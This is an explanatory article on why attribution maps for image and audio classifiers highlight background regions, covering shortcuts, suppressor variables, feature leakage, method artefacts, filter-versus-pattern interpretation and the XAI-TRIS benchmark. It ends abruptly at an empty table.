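# Attribution maps that highlight irrelevant background in images and audio

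## What attribution maps show and four reasons a background lights up

An attribution map scores each part of an input to a machine-learning model by its importance to one of the model's outputs. For a photograph, the parts are pixels or small patches, and software usually draws the scores as a heat map over the picture. Engineers use attribution maps to debug classifiers, and doctors and scientists use them to check whether a model's answer is based on sensible evidence.

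A classifier may correctly label a photograph of a dog on a lawn "dog", with high confidence, while the brightest part of the attribution map lies on the grass. Similarly, when a roadside microphone records one bark over passing traffic, the classifier may output "dog bark" while the map marks the traffic. The map can look the same in four different cases. The model may have learned to detect lawns or roads, which is what most people would conclude. The background may also help the model without predicting anything, hardly matter to the answer, or play no part in the calculation at all.

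The dog is the signal region of the photograph, the part that carries information about the label. Content that carries none is a distractor.

Attribution maps for audio are usually drawn on a spectrogram. To make one, software cuts the recording into short overlapping windows, typically a few hundredths of a second long, and computes how much energy each window contains at each frequency. The result is a grid with time along one axis and frequency along the other, where each cell's brightness shows its energy. A bark appears as a short burst of stacked bands, and traffic as a long smear at low frequencies. The attribution map gives each cell a score. In a photograph, a dog hides the grass behind it, but sounds mix, so the cells where the bark appears also contain some traffic noise.

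### From a class score to a map

A classifier that chooses among several labels first computes an unbounded number for each, called the class score or logit $S_c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$. If the logits are 4 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for horse, the probability of "dog" is 94%. If the cat logit drops to −1, that probability rises to 98% even though the dog logit is unchanged, so a map of the probability can highlight a patch that only lowers the cat logit. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the logit for this reason when they generated images to maximise a class score, and they also computed their attribution maps from it.

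The gradient map scores each pixel by how fast the logit $S$ of the class in question changes when the pixel's value $x_i$ changes slightly. The score is $|\partial S/\partial x_i|$, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel.

Gradient times input multiplies the slope, sign included, by the pixel's value, giving $x_i \cdot \partial S/\partial x_i$. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates how this differs from the gradient alone with a formula for a person's capital in ten years, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The gradient ranks the second investment higher, at 10 against 1.05. For someone with 100,000 in the first and 1,000 in the second, gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, which ranks the first higher. The rankings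 differ because the gradient measures sensitivity to a small change in an input, while the product measures, at least for a linear model, how much the input contributes compared with having none of it.

Slopes also fail where a network's response levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 and goes flat at $x = 1$. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives no credit to the only input there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, often a black image, to the actual input:

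$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the average slope in the example is one half and the distance is 2, so the credit is 1. In general, the scores add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, which is called completeness.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the network's internals. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) cut a photograph into super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. They make copies with random patches greyed out and record the model's output for each copy. They then fit a linear model $g(z') = \sum_i w_i z'_i$ to these outputs, making copies closer to the original photograph count for more. Here $z'_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is visible and 0 if it is grey, and the coefficient $w_i$ is the patch's score.

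Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Add the parts of the input one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change in output at the moment part $i$ arrives:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(|F|-|A|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all parts and $v(A)$ is the output when only the parts in $A$ are present. Most models cannot run with pixels missing, so *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines $v(A)$ as the expected output given the parts in $A$, and approximates it. For a linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley value is $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the weight times the input's difference from its average.

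### Four causes of a bright background

If most dogs in the training photographs stood on lawns and most cats sat indoors, a model can do well on those data by detecting grass. Such a background feature is called a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately created one by training a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing LIME's maps, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. But no map in the experiment marked snow that did not affect the classifier, so the experiment did not test whether the students would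 have noticed a false highlight.

In a small experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a book of lecture notes, Birchfield (2026) put a white square of 5 × 5 pixels in the top-left corner of every automobile image in a training set of automobiles and cats. The resulting model reached 98.0% accuracy on test images with the square and 63.0% on images without it. In this case, the gradient map highlighted what the model relied on. It peaked inside the square on 96% of the marked images, while the map for a control model trained on clean images never peaked there.

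Even if traffic is just as common without barks as with them, so that traffic alone doesn't predict a bark, a model may still need it to isolate the bark's energy. Suppose one spectrogram cell, $x_1$, contains the bark's energy plus the traffic's, and a second cell, $x_2$, at a frequency the bark does not reach, contains the same amount of traffic alone. The logit $S = x_1 - x_2$ subtracts the traffic and leaves the bark. With a bark of strength 1 and traffic of strength 0.5, the cells hold 1.5 and 0.5 and the logit is 1. The slopes are 1 and −1, so a gradient map marks the traffic cell as brightly as the bark cell. Muting the traffic cell would cause false detections. With traffic of strength 2 and no bark, the logit would rise from 0 to 2, twice what a bark of strength 1 produces.

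The traffic cell is a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the label on its own that a model uses to cancel noise in an informative feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) names lighting and weather as possible suppressors in photographs. For instance, a model could use the brightness of a lawn to correct the colour of the dog's coat for the sunlight. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that integrated gradients, LIME and the common forms of Shapley values also mark suppressors, as the gradient map does. It adds that such methods do not distinguish a suppressor from background that does predict the label.

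A less intuitive reason is feature leakage, where the gradient for one input marks the places where the signal lies in other inputs. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) made images by stacking two blocks in random order. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label, and the other held a square pattern that was the same for both classes. Their networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and setting the pattern block to zero almost never changed the prediction. The gradient maps of ordinarily trained networks still marked both blocks, which Shah and colleagues attribute to leakage. In the lawn photograph, the grass to the left of the dog might light up because dogs stood on the left in other photographs. However, unchanged predictions are weaker evidence that the networks didn't depend on the pattern than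 unchanged logits would be, because a logit can change somewhat without changing the label.

In a similar-looking case, the gradient map for Birchfield's shortcut model still peaked in the empty corner on 56% of test images without the white square. That may not be leakage, because for this model the missing square is evidence that the image does not show an automobile.

Finally, the explanation method alone may cause the highlight. Sundararajan and colleagues propose an axiom, Sensitivity(b), which requires a variable's score to be zero if the network's function does not depend on that variable. A highlight that breaks this rule is a method artefact. LIME can produce one because it gives each super-pixel a single score. If a super-pixel covers part of the dog's ear and a bit of lawn, the lawn gets the ear's score even if it does not affect the output. The gradient map and integrated gradients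 obey the axiom, so if either highlights the lawn, the network's function has at least some mathematical dependence on it. This guarantee does not extend to every method that alters the backward pass or pools over regions, as Grad-CAM does when it draws a coarse map from a network's inner layers.

It is harder to say how often this happens in practice, but it certainly depends on the attribution method. In example images from the 2026 paper *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, one method, Reveal-IG, keeps most of its attribution inside the outlines of objects such as a Yorkshire terrier and an artichoke, while SmoothGrad and two other methods, applied to the same network and images, spread theirs into the background. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of an image with grey squares and found that the map focused on the main subject only when the squares were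 large. Neither comparison establishes which map is right, and a map that stays on the object may have missed a background shortcut the model really uses. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) gives stronger evidence because it used models built so that the relative importance of features was known in advance. It found that some methods were more likely than others to credit features falsely.

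Maps may highlight background partly because it is visually prominent. Haufe and colleagues describe a controlled study in which maps favoured striking image features whether those features carried label information, were a nuisance, or had never appeared in training. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that artificial lesions in medical images may make a method look better than it is because they stand out. I don't read these results as proof of artefacts in the strict sense, since a network can respond to a striking shape that was absent from its training data. Birchfield's clean model is also some evidence against this explanation, because its map never peaked on a bright white square in the corner.

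### Two questions and two meanings of "irrelevant"

People use the same attribution map to answer two different questions: which parts of the input influence the model, and which parts are statistically related to the label? *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) defines a set of features for each question. For a linear model, the influential set contains every feature with a non-zero weight. The label-related set depends only on the data and contains every feature $x_i$ for which $p(x_i, y) \neq p(x_i)\,p(y)$, where $y$ is the label. In the traffic example, the influential set is {1, 2} and the label-related set is {1}.

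Haufe and colleagues consider a hiring model that puts a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may use the attribute to predict work performance, or it may subtract the attribute's effect from other features so that its output no longer varies with sex. A map can show the same highlight in both cases.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application, using credit risk and biological discovery as examples. Haufe and colleagues hold that most uses of a map require the highlighted features to be related to the label. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates scores for cases where nobody can query the model. It uses only the data and the predictions, so its scores can only be true to the data.

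Applied to the lawn, the two questions give these answers:

| Cause of the highlight | Is the lawn related to the label? | Does the lawn influence the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Yes | Yes |
| Suppressor | Not on its own | Yes |
| Leakage | Not in this photograph | Small changes move the logit; removal rarely changes the prediction |
| Method artefact | Possibly | No |

If the lawn is a suppressor, someone interested in the data will call it irrelevant, but someone debugging the model will not, because the predictions get worse without it. With leakage, even the person debugging the model has to decide whether "influence" means a slope or the effect of removal.

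Wilming and colleagues judge whether a feature is related to the label across a whole data set, and their synthetic images keep the signal in fixed pixels. In photographs, a dog's position varies, so over thousands of images almost every pixel position sometimes contains part of a dog. Almost every position is therefore related to the label, including those that show only grass in a particular photograph. Both blocks in the images of Shah and colleagues are label-related in that sense. Photographs need a separate ground-truth map for each image, marking the parts known to carry that image's label.

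### Misplaced mass

Given a ground-truth map $G$, misplaced mass is the share of total absolute attribution that falls outside it:

$$m = \frac{\sum_{i \notin G} |a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|}$$

where $a_i$ is the score of part $i$. Suppose a coarse map divides a photograph into nine patches. The dog fills two of them, grass fills the bottom corners and a hedge fills the rest.

| Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|
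| 0.1 (hedge) | −0.2 (hedge) | 0.1 (hedge) |
| 0.3 (hedge) | 1.2 (dog) | −0.4 (hedge) |
| 0.5 (grass) | 0.8 (dog) | −0.4 (grass) |

The dog's patches have a total score of 2.0. The absolute scores of the other seven patches also add up to 2.0, so misplaced mass is 2.0 out of 4.0, or 50%. The signed scores of those seven patches add up to zero, so a signed measure would show no misplaced mass. A map with the same score everywhere would misplace seven ninths of its mass, or 78%, so 50% is better than a uniform map here, but it would be very poor for a dog that filled most of the frame.

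*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) applies the same ratio to medical images, calling it the "false positive attribution rate" and using segmentation masks as the ground truth. An object mask is not always the right choice of $G$. Sundararajan and colleagues caution that an object's context may contribute to a prediction, and their map of a cabbage butterfly also marks the leaf. If grass predicts "dog" in the data, the two grass patches belong in $G$, and misplaced mass falls from 50% to 1.1/4.0, or 27.5%, although the model and map are unchanged.

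## Linear models that subtract a distractor

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so anyone can see how it works. Its attribution map can still highlight a distractor, even if the weights are optimal and the explanation method works correctly.

### Two features and one signal

Let one feature contain a signal plus a distractor, and let another contain the distractor alone:

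$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The bark and traffic cells of the spectrogram had this form. The label depends only on $s$, and the model $f = x_1 - x_2 = s$ recovers it exactly, however strong the distractor $d$ is. A linear model with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ outputs $w_1 s + (w_1 + w_2)d$, so the distractor cancels only if $w_2 = -w_1$. A linear model that recovers the label exactly must therefore give the uninformative feature a weight of the same magnitude as the informative one.

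If $s = 1$ and $d = 3$, the features are 4 and 3, and the output is 1. The gradient is (1, −1), so gradient times input gives (4, −3). Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same result, because a linear model's gradient is the same everywhere along the path. LIME also gives (4, −3) if greying out a feature sets it to zero, because $4z'_1 - 3z'_2$ then fits the outputs perfectly.

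Shapley values with a zero baseline also give the same attributions. Adding $x_1$ first raises the output from 0 to 4, and adding it after $x_2$ raises the output from −3 to 1. The contribution of $x_1$ is 4 in both orders, and that of $x_2$ is −3 in both.

Lundberg and Lee's version of Shapley values uses expected outputs instead of setting missing features to zero. If $s$ and $d$ are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, then half of $x_1$ is expected to be signal. When only $x_1 = 4$ is known, the expected output is therefore 2. When only $x_2 = 3$ is known, the expected output stays at 0, because $x_2$ is independent of $s$. With both features known, the output is 1. The score of $x_1$ is the average of 2 − 0 and 1 − 0, or 1.5. The score of $x_2$ is the average of 0 − 0 and 1 − 2, or −0.5, which is negative because learning the size of the distractor lowers the estimate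 of the signal from 2 to 1.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Misplaced mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients, Shapley values with a zero baseline | 4 | −3 | 43% |
| Shapley values from conditional expectations | 1.5 | −0.5 | 25% |

The distractor gets credit in every case. A reader might also take its negative score to mean that traffic makes a bark less likely, although the two are independent. The score depends on more than the distractor's loudness. With $s = 1$ and no distractor, gradient times input gives (1, 0), but the conditional version gives (0.75, 0.25). Here $x_2$ gets credit because its silence implies that all of $x_1$ is signal.

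### Filters and patterns

In brain research, each electrode picks up a mixture of many sources, so extracting a signal and locating it are separate tasks. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, contrast a brain-computer interface with a surgeon. The interface needs an accurate estimate of what a paralysed patient intends, regardless of which electrodes supply it. The surgeon needs to know where a brain function is located. A surgeon who used a classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

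Haufe and colleagues use "filter" for the weights that extract a signal and "pattern" for how strongly, and with which sign, the signal appears in each feature. In the two-feature example, the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because an increase in $s$ raises $x_1$ by the same amount and does not change $x_2$.

They also give a formula for converting filters into patterns. Let the columns of a matrix $W$ hold the filters, so that the model's estimates of the signals are $\hat{s} = W^\top x$. Now describe the data in terms of these estimates, $x = A\hat{s} + \varepsilon$, with a remainder $\varepsilon$ that is uncorrelated with them. Exactly one matrix $A$ does this:

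$$A = \mathrm{Cov}(x)\, W\, \mathrm{Cov}(\hat{s})^{-1}$$

In the example, the output is $s$, and $\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,W$ lists the covariance of each feature with that output. If $s$ and $d$ are uncorrelated and $s$ has variance $\sigma_s^2$, this gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s + d,\; s) = \sigma_s^2, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(d,\; s) = 0$$

The variance of the output is also $\sigma_s^2$, and dividing by it gives $A = (1, 0)$. For a model with one output, each entry of $A$ is the slope of a regression of that feature on the output. Filters and patterns are proportional when the features are uncorrelated, which Haufe and colleagues say hardly ever happens in brain recordings.

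A suppressor can have the largest weight. In another example from the same paper, the two classes have means of 1.5 and −1.5 in $x_1$ and the same mean in $x_2$. The noise has variance 1.02 in $x_1$ and 0.15 in $x_2$, with a covariance of −0.30. When the noise in $x_2$ rises by 1, the noise in $x_1$ falls by 2 on average, so the best classifier computes $x_1 + 2x_2$ to cancel the shared noise. Compared with using $x_1$ alone, this lowers the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42 and raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92. The uninformative feature has twice the weight of the informative one, and this time the weight is positive. The pattern is again proportional to (1, 0).

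The features can also be moments in time. A classifier that compares brain activity before and after a stimulus may put a large weight on the earlier interval, when the brain has not yet responded.

The conversion can misrepresent the signal if the model extracts it poorly. Suppose training stops too early and produces $f = x_1 - 0.5x_2$, which still contains half of the distractor. If the signal and distractor each have variance 1, the formula gives (1.2, 0.4), so the pattern marks $x_2$ as well. This pattern correctly describes the model's output, which varies with the distractor, but it does not correctly describe the signal. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

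To compare filters and patterns with more features, they simulated 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor in the upper left and upper right. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 samples and correlated each map with the true pattern of the signal. The filter of an ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44, while the patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. All the filters had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights varied so little between data sets that they would have passed a significance test.

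Pushing most weights to zero, a common way to make a model easier to interpret, raised the filter's correlation only to 0.65. A sparse model may still need the suppressor, and it may drop channels that contain the signal but add little information beyond the other channels.

Haufe and colleagues found a similar difference in real recordings from 59 scalp electrodes on a person resting in a car. For each of five components of the brain's alpha rhythm, they looked for a single small current source inside the head that would produce the same scalp map. The best source's map correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 with the patterns, but only 0.27 to 0.56 with the filters. Nobody knew the true sources, but the patterns at least resembled maps a brain could produce.

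Brain researchers still use the conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity and keeps only the size of each entry, because the sign can depend on arbitrary choices such as how the classes are labelled. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to a model that predicts behaviour from connections between brain regions.

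### Known methods on data with known answers

For *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming and colleagues turned the simulation with 64 channels into a benchmark for attribution methods. Each image has 8 × 8 pixels, with the signal and the distractor in the same corners as before. The recipe for an image is

$$x = \lambda_1 a y + \lambda_2 d \rho + \lambda_3 \eta$$

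where $y$ is the label, 1 or −1, and $\rho$ is a random number that sets the strength of the distractor. The fixed images $a$ and $d$ show where signal and distractor lie, and $\eta$ is noise that is correlated across pixels. The signal's share $\lambda_1$ took five values from 0 to 0.08, and the distractor and the noise split the rest equally. At each level Wilming and colleagues made 100 data sets of 1,000 images and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each. At 0.08 the classifiers were almost perfect.

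A map counted as correct if it ranked the signal pixels, where $a$ is non-zero, above the others. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel has a higher absolute score than a randomly chosen pixel without signal. A random map gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Because a model may need only some of the signal pixels, the evaluation also used precision at a high threshold, which is mostly unaffected by signal pixels that a map leaves out.

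With no signal in the data, every method scored about 0.5, as expected. As the signal grew, LIME and two permutation methods levelled off at around 0.6. The permutation methods shuffle a pixel's values across images and measure how much worse the model becomes. Shapley values and layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output backward through a network, did moderately well. Patterns and their extension to neural networks, PatternNet, came close to 1.

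The permutation methods and relevance propagation assigned much less importance to the lower left corner, which contained signal without distractor, than to the upper right, which contained distractor without signal. When Wilming and colleagues removed the signal from the lower left, so that every signal pixel also contained distractor, the methods that had marked suppressors performed even worse.

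A map that describes the model accurately can still score low in this benchmark. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, and it loses points for including weights that the classifier has. The highest-scoring methods also benefited from the fixed position of the signal. PatternNet's maps for single images closely matched its average map and barely resembled the images. Wilming and colleagues do not claim that their numbers apply to other data.

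In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming and colleagues replaced simulation with algebra. Their data have two features, $x_1 = z + \eta_1$ and $x_2 = \eta_2$, where $z$ is the label, 1 or −1. The noise terms are Gaussian with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The classifier with the fewest errors has the weights

$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \left(1 + \left(\frac{c s_1}{s_2}\right)^2\right)^{-1/2}$$

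The factor $\alpha$ only scales the weight vector to length 1. If the noise terms are uncorrelated, $w_2$ is zero and the model does not use $x_2$. As $c$ approaches 1 with equal noise in both features, the ratio $w_2/w_1$ approaches −1, as in $x_1 - x_2$.

Several methods besides the gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and the common forms of Shapley values give $x_2$ a non-zero score whenever the noise terms are correlated. A counterfactual explanation, for example, finds the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision. For the input (4, 3) and the model $x_1 - x_2$, the nearest point on the boundary is (3.5, 3.5), so the counterfactual raises the distractor by as much as it lowers $x_1$. Permutation importance also marks $x_2$. So does pixel flipping, a popular test of other methods that removes features and measures how much worse the predictions get, because removing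 $x_2$ does make them worse.

The pattern gives $x_2$ a score of exactly zero. So do marginal plots and a ranking method called FIRM, which both average the output over the inputs that actually occur with each value of a feature. One form of Shapley values, which divides up the variance that the model explains, gives zero when applied to a single trained model, but not when a separate model is trained for each set of features. All the successful methods use the correlations in the training data, not just the weights.

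Some evidence suggests that suppressors matter less when the signal is strong. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) pointed out that the examples from 2013 had weak signals. They took resting recordings from electrodes inside one patient's brain, added an artificial signal to some of the 38 usable channels, and varied its strength. Their two types of linear classifier gave channels without signal too high a rank only when the signal was weak, and such channels seldom reached the top ten. The usual alternative, testing one channel at a time, produced false positives when the signal was strong.

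This is reassuring, but it does not follow from the optimal weights. The ratio $w_2/w_1 = -cs_1/s_2$ contains no term for signal strength, so the best classifier weights the suppressor just as heavily, relative to $x_1$, when the signal is strong. A likely explanation is that training limited the size of the weights, and once the classes were far apart, putting weight on noise helped little. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda also used natural background activity, whereas the distractor in the earlier simulation was six times as large as the signal. They acknowledge that it is hard to know which case a real data set resembles.

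### Should a map mark the suppressor?

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues call for methods with the "statistical association property", which means a feature gets a non-zero score only if it is, on its own, statistically related to the label. They argue that people already read maps this way. For instance, a radiologist who sees a cancer model's map highlight tissue unrelated to cancer may reject a model that works well, and a biologist may spend years on a gene that only helped the model cancel noise.

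Such models also raise the question of what it means to say that a model "uses" a feature. The output of $x_1 - x_2$ is statistically independent of $x_2$, so in ordinary data nobody could tell from the outputs that the distractor had changed.

The opposing view is that a map is wrong if it hides a weight, because the weight is a fact about the model. Chen and colleagues defend this view when people want to understand the model itself, which they think is most cases. They favour "interventional" Shapley values, which set features without regard to their correlations, so a feature that the model ignores always gets zero. "Observational" Shapley values, which are based on conditional expectations, lack this guarantee. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths among 25,535 people without using body mass index, body mass index still got nonzero observational values because it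 correlates with waist size and other features that the model used.

They then tested both versions on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model the interventional score is how much the output changes when a feature moves to its average. But the test is also the right one for an applicant who wants a different decision from this bank.

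The observational version did better at biological discovery. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, summed the values for 40 randomly chosen genes and added noise to create an artificial drug response, then trained a sparse linear model to predict it. When several genes are correlated, such a model tends to use only one of them. Observational values spread the credit among the correlated genes and recovered more of the 40 true genes.

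Chen and colleagues describe the two versions as "true to the model" and "true to the data", but the second version, observational values, does not satisfy Haufe and colleagues. In the two-feature example, it gave the distractor −0.5 even though the distractor is unrelated to the label. Observational values account for correlations between features, but such a correlation is what makes a suppressor useful. The choice between the versions remains contested even apart from suppressors. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls it a source of controversy and computes both.

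Much of the disagreement is about what it means to change a feature. Suppose that $x_2$ rises from 3 to 5. If the traffic got louder, $x_1$ also rises, from 4 to 6, and the output stays at 1. If someone edits only the $x_2$ cell in the file, the output drops to −1. Most attribution methods measure the effect of the edit. This effect is a real property of the function, and it matters if a sensor fails or an attacker tampers with the input. But if recordings always contain the same traffic in both cells, the edit produces an input that the model will never receive.

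### Features that matter only together

Requiring each feature to be related to the label excludes features that matter only in combination. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be 1 or −1, like two independent coin tosses, and let the label be their product. Neither feature alone gives any information about the label, but together they determine it. A method with the statistical association property must give both a score of zero, so its scores can't explain a perfect prediction. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept for this reason that looking at one feature at a time is not enough.

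They trace the trouble with suppressors to cause and effect. In their example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose $G$ to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose follows

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for a diabetic and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients and has no connection with breakfast. Suppose the reading is 130. By Bayes' rule, the probability of diabetes is about 99.9% if $C$ was 10, 21% if it was 60, and below 0.1% if it was 110. Observational Shapley values therefore show a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. Within this calculation it is, because it explains the high glucose. But a reader might conclude that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

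Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but they become associated once the glucose reading is known. Statisticians call a common effect such as glucose a collider, and the resulting association collider bias. The signal and the distractor both affect $x_1$, so it is also a collider.

Martin and Haufe's alternative, cc-Shapley, still considers features in combination, but it treats the other features as if an experimenter had set them. Setting someone's glucose by hand breaks its link to both diabetes and breakfast, so glucose no longer carries information about either, and breakfast's score becomes zero. In the two-feature example, if $x_2$ is the direct source of the distractor in $x_1$, the same calculation gives (1.5, 0). These scores don't add up to the output of 1, so the method lacks completeness. It also requires a diagram of what causes what. A doctor can draw one for glucose, but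 it is hard to see how anyone could draw one for the pixels of a photograph.

### Which map for which purpose

The two sides agree more than their general statements suggest. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, including suppressors. Wilming and colleagues, in their benchmark paper, accept that a map of influence can help with debugging, though they think it is insufficient without knowledge of the training data. Chen and colleagues do not recommend interventional scores for finding which genes affect a disease.

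A map of the model's weights is useful to a loan applicant even if some of the features are suppressors, because it shows how to change the bank's score, though not necessarily how to become a safer borrower. A pattern is the better starting point for a scientist or a surgeon, provided that the model is accurate and the signal does not depend on combinations of features. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) starts from the same two-feature example and extends patterns to nonlinear models.

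Debugging is the hardest case, because an engineer who knows that a model uses a feature still does not know whether to remove it. Suppose an attribution map for an image classifier highlights a watermark. If the watermark predicts the label in the training data, the model has learned a shortcut and may fail on images without one. But *Feature salience* describes a model that uses the watermark only to cancel unwanted variation. Such a model need not get worse when the watermark is missing, just as $x_1 - x_2$ still equals $s$ when $d = 0$. Stopping the model from using the watermark could reduce its accuracy for no benefit. The engineer therefore also has to check whether the watermark predicts the label.

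## Distractor cancellation in non-linear image classifiers

In the two-feature example, $x_2$ recorded only the distractor. An image has no dedicated channel for the distractor, but the pixels around an object can serve the same purpose because neighbouring pixels usually share much of their noise. For example, the same sunlight falls on a dog's coat and the lawn beside it.

Suppose an object pixel contains signal plus noise, a nearby background pixel contains only noise, and the two noise terms have variance 1 and correlation $c$. Subtracting $c$ times the background pixel from the object pixel leaves noise with variance $1 - c^2$. If the noise is independent in every pixel, $c$ is zero and the background pixel does not help. Blurring the noise with a Gaussian filter makes the background pixel a suppressor, because it correlates the noise in nearby pixels. If the filter has a standard deviation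 of 10 pixels, the correlation at distance $r$ is $e^{-r^2/400}$. At a distance of 8 pixels, $c$ is 0.85 and the subtraction removes 73% of the noise variance. For direct neighbours, it removes 99.5%.

### The XAI-TRIS benchmark

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses this effect to test attribution methods on non-linear problems. Its images are greyscale, 64 × 64 pixels, and contain T- and L-shaped tetrominoes, the four-square shapes from Tetris. The background is white noise, which is independent in every pixel; correlated noise, made with the 10-pixel blur just described; or a photograph from ImageNet, a large public image collection. White noise contains no suppressors, so it serves as the comparison.

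The four tasks each have 40,000 images per background. In the linear task, one class has a T near the top left and the other has an L near the bottom right, and the shape adds brightness to the background. The multiplicative task uses the same shapes and positions, but the shape scales the background instead. Because the noise varies symmetrically around zero, scaling it doesn't change the average brightness, and a linear model cannot detect the shape. In the third task, a T or an L appears at a random position and rotation. In the fourth, called XOR, both shapes appear in every image, each brighter or darker than the background, and the label depends on whether the two match.

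The ground-truth map contains the pixels of the shapes. In the linear and multiplicative tasks it contains both positions, since an empty corner is as informative as a filled one. In the XOR task, no pixel on its own is related to the label, so Clark and colleagues also count pixels that determine the label by construction.

The researchers trained a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. They computed attribution maps with sixteen methods, including LIME, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and several approximations of Shapley values. Four baselines did not use the model: random numbers, the absolute pixel values of the image, and two edge filters. The Sobel filter responds where brightness changes quickly from pixel to pixel, and the Laplace filter responds where that rate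 of change varies.

### Earth mover's distance

One of the benchmark's measures is the earth mover's distance. It treats the absolute scores of a map as a pile of earth with a total mass of 1, and the ground-truth map as a second pile of the same mass. The distance is the least work, mass times distance carried, that turns the first pile into the second. Clark and colleagues convert it into a score for which higher is better:

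$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{OT(|a|, G)}{\delta_{\max}}$$

Here $OT$ is the least work and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance between any two pixels, which is 89 pixels in these images. Suppose a map shows a small tetromino with exactly the right shape but in the wrong place. The score is 1 − 20/89, or 0.78, if it is 20 pixels off and 0.55 if it is 40 pixels off, but misplaced mass is 100% in both cases.

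The score is never close to zero in practice. For a small object in the middle of the image, a uniform map still scores about 0.73. The measure also penalizes attribution to suppressors only lightly, because the most useful suppressors lie right next to the object, so their mass only has to move a short distance. A second measure, importance mass accuracy, penalizes it more heavily. It is the share of attribution that falls on the ground-truth pixels, or one minus misplaced mass.

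### Correlated noise makes the maps worse

For each task and background, Clark and colleagues chose the shape's weight $\alpha$ so that the models could reach at least 80% accuracy. In the additive tasks, the background has weight $1 - \alpha$. The table gives $\alpha$ and the range of test accuracies across the models that can solve the task.

| Task | White noise | Correlated noise | ImageNet |
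|---|---|---|---|
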